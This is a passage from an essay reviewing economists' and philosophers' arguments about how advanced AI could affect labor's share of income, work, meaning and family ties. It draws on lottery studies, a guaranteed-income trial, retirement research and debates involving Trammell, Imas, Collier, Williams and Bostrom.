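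To include this, Trammell replaces the fixed limit of 10 with a number N that inventions can raise, and the formula becomes u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L). If L is again 1, and K and N both start at 10, labor's share is 9%. If the quantity of machine-made goods then rises to 100 and nobody invents anything, labor's share rises to 99%. If N also rises to 100, labor's share falls to 1%. Labor's share therefore depends mostly on how fast inventors, who might themselves be AI systems, come up with things that people want.

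Coca-Cola shows how this can happen to a product that people love. The original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, even though only one company makes Coke and it can choose the most profitable amount to sell. Coke's share might well have grown if rivals had only produced more and more 7Up, but they invented hundreds of other drinks. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because a new soda does the same job as Coke, whereas a customer who wants a human therapist may not accept any machine.

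Hubmer's study gives some evidence for both economists. It finds that growth shifts spending towards labor-intensive goods, as Imas says, but that in recent decades new uses for machines have lowered the American labor share by more than this shift raised it. Imas replies that accounting rules changed over those decades, and that an analysis with consistent rules finds no fall.

Trammell doesn't think positional goods will preserve the labor share either. Rich people can compete by hiring larger staffs, but they can also compete over who owns the best football team, the most rockets or the most money. Those who prefer to compete by investing will save more, so over time they will own more of the wealth. Patel's example in the podcast is Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares. Imas answered that rich people have usually wanted other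 people's admiration, and that many built libraries. He had no reply to the possibility that a few people who never tire of accumulating wealth could come to dominate the economy.

### The limit on time

Today, people can benefit from most human labor without spending any time on it. A man who buys a chair doesn't have to sit and watch the carpenter. If machines can make better chairs, the human work that keeps its value will mostly be work whose point is contact with the person, and contact takes up the customer's time as well as the worker's. Trammell therefore uses another formula, in which L is the share of their time that people spend on human-provided goods:

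u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^−K) + L

In this formula, an hour with people is worth 1 and an hour with machine-made goods is worth N(1 − e^−K), where N now measures the goods' quality. People spend all their time with each other until the machine hour is worth more than 1, and then they spend none. If N is 2 and K is 0.5, for example, the machine hour is worth 0.79, so people spend all their time together. If K rises to 1, the machine hour is worth 1.26, and they stop. Lowering the price of human company wouldn't change this, because the formula contains no prices. Similarly, most people wouldn't ride a horse to work today even if it were free, because the ride would be slow and bumpy.

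This all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the hundredth hour with people is worth as much as the first. Most of us would give up a tenth dinner party this month much more readily than the only one. If the last term were 2√L instead of L, the first hours of company would be worth far more than later ones. Human company would then shrink but not disappear, with people spending a quarter of their time with each other when a machine hour is worth 2, and a ninth when it is worth 3.

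The formula also treats time with people and time with machines as alternatives, though a family can play an AI-made game together. Trammell accepts that technology can improve human contact, as good loudspeakers improve a concert, but he expects it to improve purely machine-made entertainment at least as much.

Of his arguments, this one bears most directly on family life, because it also applies to company that nobody pays for. A grandfather's stories are free, but they take up an hour of his granddaughter's evening, and she may have something more exciting to do. Trammell mentions a 2026 argument by the economist Yanagimoto that a big part of the reason people have fewer children is that raising a child is about as enjoyable as it ever was, while the other things parents could do with their time keep getting better. If so, governments can't do much about falling birth rates by paying for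 nurseries.

### What the two economists still disagree about

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objected to its use of rich people's spending as evidence. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, he wrote, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet "we still spend a share of ~0 on human performers". He concluded that new products can cancel out the whole effect of getting richer. Looking at today's billionaires to predict how ordinary people will spend in a far richer future would be like looking at a medieval lord to predict how an American on $40,000 spends today.

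Imas replied that the medieval comparison doesn't work, because a lord who wanted a shirt had to pay somebody to sew it. Today's rich can buy excellent machine-made versions of nearly everything, and they still spend heavily on people. Trammell answered that they can't yet buy things nobody has invented. He seems right, because rich people's preference for a human waiter over a vending machine doesn't show whether they would still choose people over an entertainment that doesn't exist yet.

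Imas made a stronger point when he objected to judging the whole relational sector by singers and dancers. He preferred the example of a doctor, who spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. If AI did that work and made the diagnosis too, patients might still pay extra for a doctor to explain it and comfort them. The job would then belong to the relational sector. Trammell accepted that if medicine and coffee count as partly relational, the share of spending on such things may have risen a lot over the centuries and could keep rising.

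But the doctor's example doesn't guarantee many jobs for doctors. If a doctor now spends a quarter of her day talking to patients, a hospital that automates the rest could offer the same conversations with a quarter of the doctors. All of the doctors would stay busy only if patients wanted four times as much time with them and could pay for it.

By June their views had become fairly similar. Imas claims only that the labor share won't shrink to nothing, not that it will rise or hold steady. He accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income, that buyers have limited time, and that his argument works best for rich countries. Poorer countries that live by selling cheap goods to rich ones could lose those sales before their people can afford many human services. Trammell's central prediction is a low share, but he says it "could go either way". He finds it hard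 to imagine that people will ever pay less to watch humans play football than to watch robots do it.

Both economists would need to know how much extra people will pay to have a person do a job that a machine can also do. "We don't have any data", Imas told Patel. He proposed asking people to choose between versions of a service at different prices, with a person doing all of the work, one part of it or none. He said his story fails if people turn out to value each other's work only for what it produces, as they once valued the work of horses.

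A few researchers have begun to ask such questions. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China*, 1,034 members of the public and 826 health workers chose between hypothetical medical services. Both groups disliked services that offered only a chatbot. Members of the public preferred AI advice that a clinician had checked, and liked seeing a doctor in person best. This fits Imas's forecast, but they may have chosen the doctor because they expected fewer mistakes. *AI as Doctors* (Chan and Cutler, 2026) describes an American survey that could help test this explanation, because it varies how well the AI and the doctor perform and whether the patient already knows the doctor. If patients still pay more for a doctor they know is less accurate than the AI, they must want something other than accuracy.

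In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta asked 1,989 Americans about five uses of chatbots. Interest was highest in practical help and lowest in romance. Making the chatbot free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance. The economists attribute this difference partly to how using one would look to others. The findings only partly support Imas. People resist machine company even when it is free, but if the reason is embarrassment, they may stop resisting once their friends are using it too.

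### Humans want humans, but do they pay them?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is more confident than Imas. His essay *AI and the Human Condition* responds to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. According to Albrecht's (2026) summary in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Trammell and Patel argued that labor's share of income would go to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then stop inequality from becoming extreme. Thompson doubts that machines so capable would still obey human owners and today's property laws. If they did, he thinks, everyone could have whatever they wanted, and it might not matter much who owned the robots.

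Thompson also expects new kinds of work to appear, as they did when Americans left farming. His own job is an example, since nobody made podcasts thirty years ago. He predicts that nearly everyone will prefer human lovers to robots, however good the robots become. He therefore expects courtship to support an economy of things made by people, because a perfect gift that a machine could make for everybody won't impress anyone. He also argues that if Trammell and Patel expect envy to survive amid plenty, they should expect people's desire for each other to survive too.

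That last point is fair, and in a later essay Trammell says that he and Patel should have questioned their assumption that machines could replace all human labor. But Thompson's examples don't show that many people could make a living this way. One podcaster can entertain millions of listeners, and Trammell points out that labor's share of income could stay up because of a few star entertainers while everyone else's wages shrank as a share of the economy. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* observes that bars all over the United States still pay live bands, including some terrible ones. But many musicians also need other income.

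### A small share can still be a good wage

Wages can be high even if workers receive a small share of total income. Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60 of it. If machines raise output to $10,000 and the workers' share falls to 5%, they receive $500, more than eight times as much. Trammell compares people among robots to Italians among the rest of the world. Italians earn only a small part of the world's income, but they earn more than they would if they were alone on Earth, because they can trade with everyone else.

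Trammell thinks wages will probably rise for this reason, at least in the simplest models. He also thinks they could fall to zero if machine-made experiences become so good that nobody wants to spend time on human ones. The $500 is also only an average. It would do little for a waiter if most of it went to footballers, or if his rent had risen tenfold because land was still scarce.

The labor share also leaves out what people do for each other without pay. If a couple lose their jobs and look after their own baby instead of paying a nursery worker, total wages fall, but the baby sees more of her parents. Total wages rise if a widower pays a young man to play cards with him because his sons have stopped visiting.

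## How do people live when they do not need to work?

Many people expect that if machines take over most paid work, people will still have their relationships. Imas's relational sector is one version of this idea, since many of its workers would earn their living partly by being good company. Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), thinks the prediction is right and dreads it. She finds warmth in three groups that built their lives around relationships instead of jobs, but also constant gossip, hostility to outsiders and pressure to conform.

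### A duke, some society women and the West End of Boston

Collier begins with the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier at Versailles under Louis XIV. Courtiers got land and lucrative positions through their connections, and they didn't see work as a source of meaning. Saint-Simon's memoirs show that he spent much of his life arguing over questions such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and what they were wearing. Catherine the Great was far more open-minded than Saint-Simon, but her memoirs describe much the same life at the Russian court, so his character can't fully explain how he lived.

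The sociologist Susan Ostrander studied upper-class women in a Midwestern American city for a book published in 1984. Only one of them had a job. The others entertained, supported their husbands, made sure their children married suitable people and, above all, volunteered, mostly by raising money for operas, hospitals and charities whose boards they sat on. About a third disliked the volunteer work but felt they had to do it, and few cared much whether it achieved anything. One said, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." On the whole they enjoyed their lives, but they belonged to the same few clubs, and a woman who came from an equally grand family in another city still called herself an outsider after twenty years.

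Another sociologist, Herbert Gans, lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958. The men there did work, but they thought little about their jobs and spent most evenings talking with the same relatives and childhood friends. Collier finds a lot to like in this life. But boys who did too well at school risked merciless bullying, and when one family moved to a better-off town, people stopped visiting them. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents repeatedly failed to organise against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

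Collier argues that people in all three groups got their standing from belonging to a family, a class or a circle of friends. Each member's behaviour reflected on the others, so they watched one another closely and were careful about whom they let in. She accepts that people can live meaningful lives without work, as most people in history have. But she thinks they need the respect of their peers, and a job lets them earn it through what they do.

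Collier adds an argument about friendship from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers Adam Smith, David Hume and Adam Ferguson. They argued that before impersonal markets and bureaucracies, people needed relatives and allies to survive, so every relationship was partly a deal. People who can earn a living from strangers are free to choose friends because they like them. If the philosophers were right, friendship improved when people came to need each other less. Collier fears that losing work would reverse this, because people would have to get all their respect and sense of identity from those close to them.

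### Was the lack of work to blame?

Three cases can't show that life without work makes people clannish, especially since Collier, who makes the argument, picked them. She acknowledges several problems. Saint-Simon and Catherine lived within centuries-old systems of rank. Ostrander's women had husbands with jobs, and the most ambitious West Enders had already moved away, which would make those who stayed look more conformist. Collier wonders whether male citizens of the Gulf states might be a useful modern case, but she is still looking for a good study of them.

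A more serious problem is that all these people also depended on each other for money or security. Courtiers needed the king's favour, Ostrander's women mostly lived on family money, and the West Enders had insecure jobs and little reason to trust anyone in authority. We therefore can't learn from these cases what happens when people need each other only for respect. If the wealth from AI reached everyone as an income of their own, a woman could fall out with her whole family and still pay the rent. By Smith's reasoning, her friendships should then be freer than ever. If she had to get her share through patrons and connections, Versailles would be a much better guide to what her relationships would be like.

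People with jobs can be clannish too. Offices have gossip and cliques, and many farming villages where everyone worked all day were at least as conformist as the West End. Some people with private money have also lived quite differently from Saint-Simon. Charles Darwin, who never needed a salary, spent eight years studying barnacles. He was hardly typical, but amateur athletes and volunteer lifeboat crews also earn respect for things they aren't paid to do.

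### Lottery winners

A fairer test would compare similar people who differ only in how much they need to work. Lotteries come close, because chance decides who gets the money. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, covers about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. It sorts them into groups in which only luck determined the size of the prize, then compares winners of large prizes with people in the same group who won little or nothing.

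A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, shortened the average working week by 1.3 hours, or 4%, and lowered the share of people in the workforce by two percentage points. Annual earnings fell almost at once, by about 1.1% of the prize, and stayed lower for more than ten years. But a million kronor was only about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, so most of these winners still needed to work eventually.

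Americans cut back more on work. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to follow people before and after they won state lotteries between 1999 and 2016. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a given year, households earned about 50 cents less from work, paid 10 cents less in tax on those earnings, and spent 60 cents more. Richer households gave up more of their earnings than poorer ones.

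Few lottery winners stop working altogether, at least in Sweden. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) analyses a 2005 survey in which fewer than 12% of winners had quit their jobs, about 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave, 16% had reduced their hours and 62% had done none of these. Those with bigger prizes were more likely to take leave or cut their hours. According to Innovations Report's *Lottery winners do not want their winnings to change them*, most Swedish winners told Hedenus that they lived as before, often explaining that they "are who they are".

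Unearned money also changed families, but differently for men and women. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) used the same Swedish lotteries. Winning a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years from about 16% to about 20%, and the effect seems to have been concentrated among men with below-median incomes. Over ten years, male winners had about one extra child for every 18 prizes of that size. Women's marriage and birth rates did not clearly change, but a million kronor nearly doubled a married woman's risk of divorce within two years. Men's marriages probably became more stable.

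Women who won were not clearly more likely to divorce over ten years, so the money may mainly have hastened the end of marriages that were already failing. The initial increase in divorce was also confined to women with low incomes. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that some women would benefit more from extra money if they were single, because women do more of the housework in most couples and marriage leaves them less time and freedom to enjoy the money. This would explain the divorces only if a winner also expected to keep more than half of her prize. Swedish law makes equal division the default, but the economists found that divorcing couples often end up with unequal shares.

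These divorces fit Smith's idea that people choose their relationships more freely when they need them less, since some will choose to leave. But the men's results may not apply in a world where AI makes everyone rich. A low-paid man who wins the lottery becomes richer than the other men a woman might marry, and he would not have that advantage if they all became rich too.

Costa-Font and Powdthavee (2021), in *Does Money Strengthen Our Social Ties?*, found that British lottery winners who won more were more likely to meet friends on most days. They were also less likely to talk to neighbours and had fewer people to turn to for support. Perhaps people who can pay a plumber no longer need to ask a neighbour for help. A few very large wins account for these average effects, so the study is weak evidence about how a modest income from the state would affect social ties.

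Most lottery winners kept their jobs. The clearest signs of change were slightly shorter working weeks, more marriages among men and perhaps more time with friends. But winners still lived among people who worked, and someone whose friends are at work all day has a good reason to work too. Studies of individual winners therefore cannot show what people would do if nobody needed to work.

### A guaranteed income

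If AI took people's jobs, government support might look more like regular payments than a jackpot. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied a programme in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. The larger payments raised recipients' household income by about 40%. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often argued that people may need a basic income if AI takes over their work.

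People who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the workforce. In time diaries kept on a phone app, they reported spending most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not report spending noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills.

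Participants also reported through the app who they were with. Recipients' time with friends, children and other people hardly changed. The only clear drop was in time with their bosses, and it was no longer statistically significant once Vivalt and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made. Marriage and divorce didn't change significantly either. Recipients reported higher wellbeing than the comparison group in the first year, but about the same by the second.

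These results suggest that people with more free time do not automatically spend it with each other, but the extra time was only an hour or two a week. Recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, and $12,000 a year is too little for most families to live on. Somebody who quits a job may struggle to find another when the payments end.

### Retiring is different from losing a job

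Retired people are probably the largest group who live without working, and Collier leaves them out. Many do seem to lack purpose. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people and found that fully retired people reported less sense of purpose than workers, while partly retired people reported about as much. A few hours of work a week may be enough to preserve a sense of purpose, or people may keep working part-time because they are healthy and already have one.

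Poor health can both force people to retire and make life feel aimless, so simply comparing retirees with workers may make retirement look more harmful than it is. *Purpose in Life in Older Adults*, a research review, describes how Yemiscigil and colleagues tried to separate the effects of retirement and poor health. In an American survey, they first found the usual link between retirement and a lower sense of purpose. But when they used a method designed to isolate the effect of retirement, they found that it increased people's sense of purpose in the early years of retirement, especially among people of low socioeconomic status.

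The kind of job people leave could explain much of this. In interviews for *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability*, a retired nurse said it felt odd not to be a nurse any more, while someone who had disliked their job felt they had lost little. If the kind of job does matter, surgeons replaced by AI might lose more of their sense of purpose than warehouse workers would.

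Losing a job against one's will is much worse. In 1930, the textile factory that supported Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, closed during the Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues studied the village over the next two years and published their results in 1933. Nobody had a job in about three-quarters of the village's 478 families. People had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, although the library had stopped charging, and clubs lost members. Men stood about in the street and could hardly say how they had spent the day. Women, who still had households to run, walked faster and stopped less often. The researchers classed about seven in ten families as resigned and fewer than a quarter as "unbroken".

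The villagers had lost their wages as well as their work, and the unbroken families had the most money on average. Poverty therefore probably explains part of the apathy, but it can't easily explain why people stopped borrowing free books. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, regular contact with others outside the family, shared goals and a recognised place in society.

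In 2014, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data to separate joblessness from the shame that can come with it. They found that long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. Nobody expects pensioners to look for work, and if the same were true of everyone, being out of work might hurt much less than it did in Marienthal.

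This is also a problem for some of Collier's evidence about how much people value their jobs. She quotes workers who were desperate to return after the COVID-19 lockdowns, including a Las Vegas bartender who said, "We want to feel useful." But his situation was very different from a planned, well-funded retirement. He had lost his job suddenly, in a society where most adults are supposed to have one, and at a time when he couldn't easily see his friends.

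Pensioners are not a perfect model of life without work either, because most of them worked for decades. A 25-year-old who has never had a job, and never expects to have one, would need some other way to feel like an adult, and none of these studies covers people in that position.

### Satisfaction and meaning

Money and free time may make people more satisfied without making their lives feel more meaningful. Stevenson reports that life satisfaction rises with income both within and between countries, with no clear level at which it stops. But it rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling an income from $20,000 to $40,000 should raise satisfaction about as much as doubling one from $200,000 to $400,000. If AI doubled a country's total income, average satisfaction would therefore rise much more if the gains were widely shared than if they went mostly to the rich.

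Lottery winners provide better evidence that money causes some of this. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. They also tended to be happier, but Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?* says this difference could have been due to chance.

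In the Gallup World Poll, which covered 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they accounted for how religious people were. Other measures, such as whether people had felt proud of something the day before, have little connection with a country's income.

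Stevenson also describes a Japanese government survey that asked people to rate their *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living, from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes gave slightly higher ratings, but volunteering and taking part in the community mattered much more. She concludes that income by itself adds very little meaning to life, and that earning more may reduce meaning if people give up friends, volunteering or church to do it.

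These are correlations, so people who already have a strong sense of purpose may volunteer more. Also, Ostrander's women volunteered constantly, but several doubted that it did any good. Still, if Stevenson is right, people who no longer needed to work could keep many of their sources of meaning and would have more time for them. The guaranteed-income trial suggests that they wouldn't necessarily spend that time on them.

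### Could people have too much meaning?

Cowen instead expects people to have "a surfeit of meaning", at least for the next few decades, because they will have to rebuild nearly every institution. He points out that Americans took forty years to work out how best to distribute electricity. He thinks AI should spread faster, but still take far longer than a year or two. He expects many people to find work collecting data for AI systems, taking part in medical experiments or helping other countries adapt AI to their own ways of life.

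Cowen is predicting that work will continue more than he is describing life without it. He doesn't expect mass unemployment. He expects AI to become better than people at debating what makes a government legitimate, for example, but doubts that people will let it settle the question for them. His surfeit of meaning therefore depends partly on people keeping important jobs for themselves after machines can do them better. They might well do so in politics, but it is harder to see why a company would keep people doing its accounts.

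Cowen also tends to equate meaning with high stakes and excitement, but people who lose their place in the old system may feel only the stress. He predicts that over 20 to 25 years, about two-thirds of the well-educated Londoners who now prosper in law, finance and consulting by following the rules will be "toast". He jokes that their American equivalents will end up as middle managers in Houston on $300,000 a year, which they would consider horrible. They would be far better off than the weavers of Marienthal, but they too would have lost the position they had built their lives on.

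The rebuilding could even weaken some of the sources of meaning in Stevenson's data. Somebody who works every evening to keep up with AI has less time to volunteer. Cowen also expects people to take religious questions to AI instead of priests, and guesses that about 2% will use it to create their own sacred books. A man who studies the Bible alone with a chatbot may still find meaning in his faith, and may learn more than his pastor could teach him. But if much of the benefit of religion comes from belonging to a congregation, he may lose that benefit when he no longer sees the people he used to see on Sundays.

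## Would people still need one another if machines did everything better?

Cowen's surfeit of meaning depends on people keeping important work for themselves. The constancy claim faces a harder test if machines do everything better, including what friends and relatives now do for each other without pay. Altman's remark that humans are hard-wired to care about each other is the start of an answer, but the full argument needs three premises:

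1. People are born with a strong tendency to become attached to other people.
2. What they want most from each other can't come from a machine.
3. AI won't change what people are like.

If all of these are true, people will keep seeking each other out however good the machines become. But they might not need each other, because a woman can want her brother's company without relying on him for anything.

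### Do people form bonds because they are useful to each other?

There is good evidence that people are born ready to form attachments. In *What's the future of AI relationships?*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman calls humans "deeply wired for connection", unlike most animal species. In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow took baby rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Even when only the wire dummy gave milk, the babies spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, which suggests that food isn't the main reason monkeys form attachments.

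The experiment also poses a problem for Altman, because the monkeys clung to a dummy. An inborn need for attachment doesn't guarantee that animals will attach to their own kind. But the dummy was a poor substitute. Many monkeys raised without their mothers couldn't mate normally as adults, and some neglected or attacked their own babies.

In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, Dan Williams predicts that people will need each other less. He argues that people cooperate, win respect and form bonds partly because they are useful to each other, so machines that meet their needs better than other people can would give them less reason to do so.

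Suppose two neighbours take turns looking after each other's children. Each values an evening out at $60 and would pay $25 to avoid an evening with the other's children, so each gains $35 from a swap. Then a robot that looks after children just as well becomes available for $5 an evening. Each neighbour can now gain $55 without the other, $20 more than from swapping. They will keep swapping only if seeing each other is worth more than $20 to each of them.

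Both women are as warm as before, but when one makes a tactless remark, the other no longer has a practical reason to overlook it. Many friendships also begin with arrangements like this, between people who wouldn't otherwise have chosen each other. The robot could suit both neighbours perfectly and still prevent a friendship that neither expected.

Respect may depend on usefulness too. In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that people defer to highly skilled people partly to stay close to them and learn from them. A young cook with a perfect AI teacher has less reason to defer to an old chef. Yet chess players still admire Magnus Carlsen, although their phones can show them better moves than his, so admiration can continue after it stops being useful.

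Affection may outlast its purpose in the same way. In 1996 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides pointed out that a friend who kept track of favours would desert you when you fell ill, because a sick person is unlikely to return them. They argued that people therefore evolved to seek friends who would see them as irreplaceable. If they are right, real friends don't keep count, which supports Altman. But a machine that listened better than your friends would make them easier to replace.

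A parent's love is the clearest example of a bond that doesn't rest on usefulness, since parents love newborns who can do nothing for them. In *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer found that Americans came to treasure children more as children stopped earning money. In the 1870s, people paid others to take unwanted babies. Half a century later, couples were paying $1,000 or more to adopt one. Parents were also having fewer children by then, and may have loved each one more intensely.

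Help for elderly parents is a closer test of Williams's argument, because some governments have taken over much of what families used to do. In 2009, the sociologists Martina Brandt, Klaus Haberkern and Marc Szydlik compared European countries and found that where public services were generous, fewer people gave their parents intensive personal care, but more gave them occasional help with things like housework and paperwork. This counts against Williams, because adult children kept helping in lighter ways instead of staying away. However, a superintelligent system would also do the housework and paperwork, and it isn't obvious what lighter help would remain.

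A parent's love also doesn't guarantee that the child will be as attached in return. A father may love his daughter regardless of what she does for him, but she becomes attached to him largely because he comes when she cries. If a machine comes instead, she may become less attached to him, even if he loves her as much as ever.

### Can a machine give people what they want from each other?

Altman's argument also requires that people can provide something important that machines can't. Prvulovich (2025) argues in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* that AI can't be a better friend than a human because it's doubtful that AI counts as a friend at all. Nearly every philosophical account of friendship requires some kind of mutuality, and he thinks AI lacks both mutuality and authenticity.

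Many users don't seem to experience chatbots this way. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* describes research in which people credit chatbots with empathy and care. In a May 2026 episode of the *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast*, which he hosts with Williams, the philosopher Henry Shevlin predicted that the public will widely come to treat AI as conscious, mostly because of how it talks, and long before scientists agree on whether it is. He and Williams discussed the biologist Richard Dawkins, who talked with Claude for three days and then told it that it was conscious, whether it knew it or not.

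Williams thinks Shevlin is probably right about the public, but notes that some people strongly resist the idea. Shevlin sees a slim chance that people will get used to talking machines and stop being impressed by them, much as most characters in *Star Wars* treat the robot C-3PO as a kind of pet.

Even if Prvulovich is right about friendship, Altman could still be wrong about the future, because whether people turn to a machine depends on what they believe about it, not on whether it truly cares about them. A widow who is convinced that her AI companion loves her will plan her evenings around it, and her friends will see less of her even if she is making a terrible mistake.

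Even an AI that really cared about someone might not give them what a friend does. Shevlin asks whether it would be acceptable to design AI systems that genuinely love serving us, which he calls the house elf problem. Williams is inclined to think it would be, and Shevlin much less so. The people served might have a different complaint, because a friend's affection is valuable partly because the friend could have withheld it. Dogs are a reason not to put too much weight on this complaint. People have bred them for thousands of years to be fond of humans, and owners don't seem to value their dog's welcome any less for that.

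### Could AI change human nature?

Some people may alter the hard-wiring Altman describes. He expects some to "plug in" to computers, though brain implants have so far mostly helped people with paralysis or brain disorders. An implant that lets a paralysed man move a cursor doesn't change what he wants, but doctors have changed what people want by accident. In 2014, a Dutch team described a man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after doctors began stimulating part of his brain. When the stimulator was off, he went back to his old favourites.

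Drugs can change desires too. Semaglutide, which millions of people take to lose weight, makes them want less food, and in a small trial published in 2025 it also reduced cravings for alcohol. Attachment seems harder to adjust, though in 2004 researchers altered one gene's activity in the brains of male meadow voles, which don't usually form couples, and the voles began to prefer a familiar partner. In 2023 another team found that prairie voles, which do form lasting couples, still did so without the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone scientists had long thought essential to such bonds. If several biological mechanisms support attachment, removing one may do little, but a superintelligent system could presumably find the others.

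People might not use this knowledge to weaken their attachments. A mother will refuse a pill that would stop her loving her children, because she loves them. This gives Altman's claim some support that he doesn't mention. But attachment is less likely to prevent small changes that people have good reasons to want. A widower might take something to dull his grief, and parents might choose to have calmer, more self-sufficient children. After several generations, such choices could make people need each other less, even if nobody intended that.

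Much longer lives could change families even if human desires stayed the same. index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly* reports that Bostrom thinks AI could extend human life almost without limit. A marriage with a 1% chance of ending in divorce each year has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, but less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. This is too pessimistic for couples whose risk of divorce falls with time, but there is no evidence about marriages that long.

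Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, would unsettle family life further. If somebody copied a woman's mind, she and the copy would both remember marrying the same husband. It is unclear whether such minds are possible, and nothing like this seems likely in the 2030s, the period most of Altman's essay covers.

Over longer periods, the assumption that people will stay much as they are looks weak. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias, notes that Bostrom asks how creatures very much like himself would want to live for eons. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, calls it a fantasy that humans would run a perfected universe while keeping the biology and desires they evolved on the African savanna. Davis thinks that anyone who lived to see such a world would change and would want to.

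### Losing the need to work, and losing the need to do anything

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which machines could make people redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all paid work. People then need what he calls a leisure culture, which would teach them to enjoy things like conversation, nature, sport and the arts. He considers this a relatively superficial problem, though the courtiers and society women Collier describes suggest that a leisure culture can go wrong.

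Under deep redundancy, machines are also better at almost everything people now do for themselves. You wouldn't need to exercise or study if tiny robots could condition your body while you slept and AI could edit new knowledge into your brain. Calum Chace, who writes about the future of AI, suggests that shopping, gardening and collecting antiques might also come to feel pointless. A man who loves growing beans, for example, may enjoy it partly because there would be no beans without his work, and he would lose that reason if a machine could grow them for him.

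In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. People have always had to earn money, brush their teeth and look after someone, and it is unclear what would give their lives structure without such tasks. He extended the point to friendship, saying that people would lose one way of being useful to each other if AI became better company than they are.

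Parenting is Bostrom's hardest case, since many people see it as the best example of something they would never hand over to a machine. Arena Magazine describes an AI nanny that is endlessly responsive and even "flawed in all the right ways". If a child would be better off with this nanny, every hour of what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" does the child some harm. In that case, a father who sometimes snaps at his son, as the nanny never would, puts his own wishes first if he insists on raising the boy himself. His love for his son, which seemed the best reason to expect family life to last, would then be a reason to let the nanny take over.

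This argument works only if anyone could in principle provide what a child needs. But part of what a boy wants may be for his own father to take the trouble, and no nanny can do that for him. The argument also requires loving parents always to choose whatever is best for the child, an obligation hardly anyone believes in today. A mother doesn't wrong her son by keeping him even if the couple next door are calmer and better read. In *Family Values* (2014), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that parents may raise their own children if they do it well enough, partly because the relationship is valuable to the parents.

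The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, adds that much of caring for someone is meeting small needs, so the value people get from helping each other might outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better. This seems right about bathing a child, but if a machine would spot early signs of meningitis that a father would miss, he should let the machine watch for them. Parents already leave diagnosis to doctors without feeling that they have given up being parents.

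How much they would hand over is harder to say. Parents who kept only the enjoyable parts might become like today's grandparents, many of whom adore the children but see them only for short visits. Such families could be very loving, but the children would need their parents far less than children do now. Chace adds that parenting couldn't fill enough of a very long life to give it purpose. Twenty years of raising children is a quarter of an 80-year life but only 2.5% of an 800-year one.

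### Grieving for work that nobody needs

Lederman writes that he has had fits of dread about automation since ChatGPT came out. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do, and machines may leave people nothing to discover. He now thinks this would matter less than he feared. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because his discovery mattered for the people it saved.

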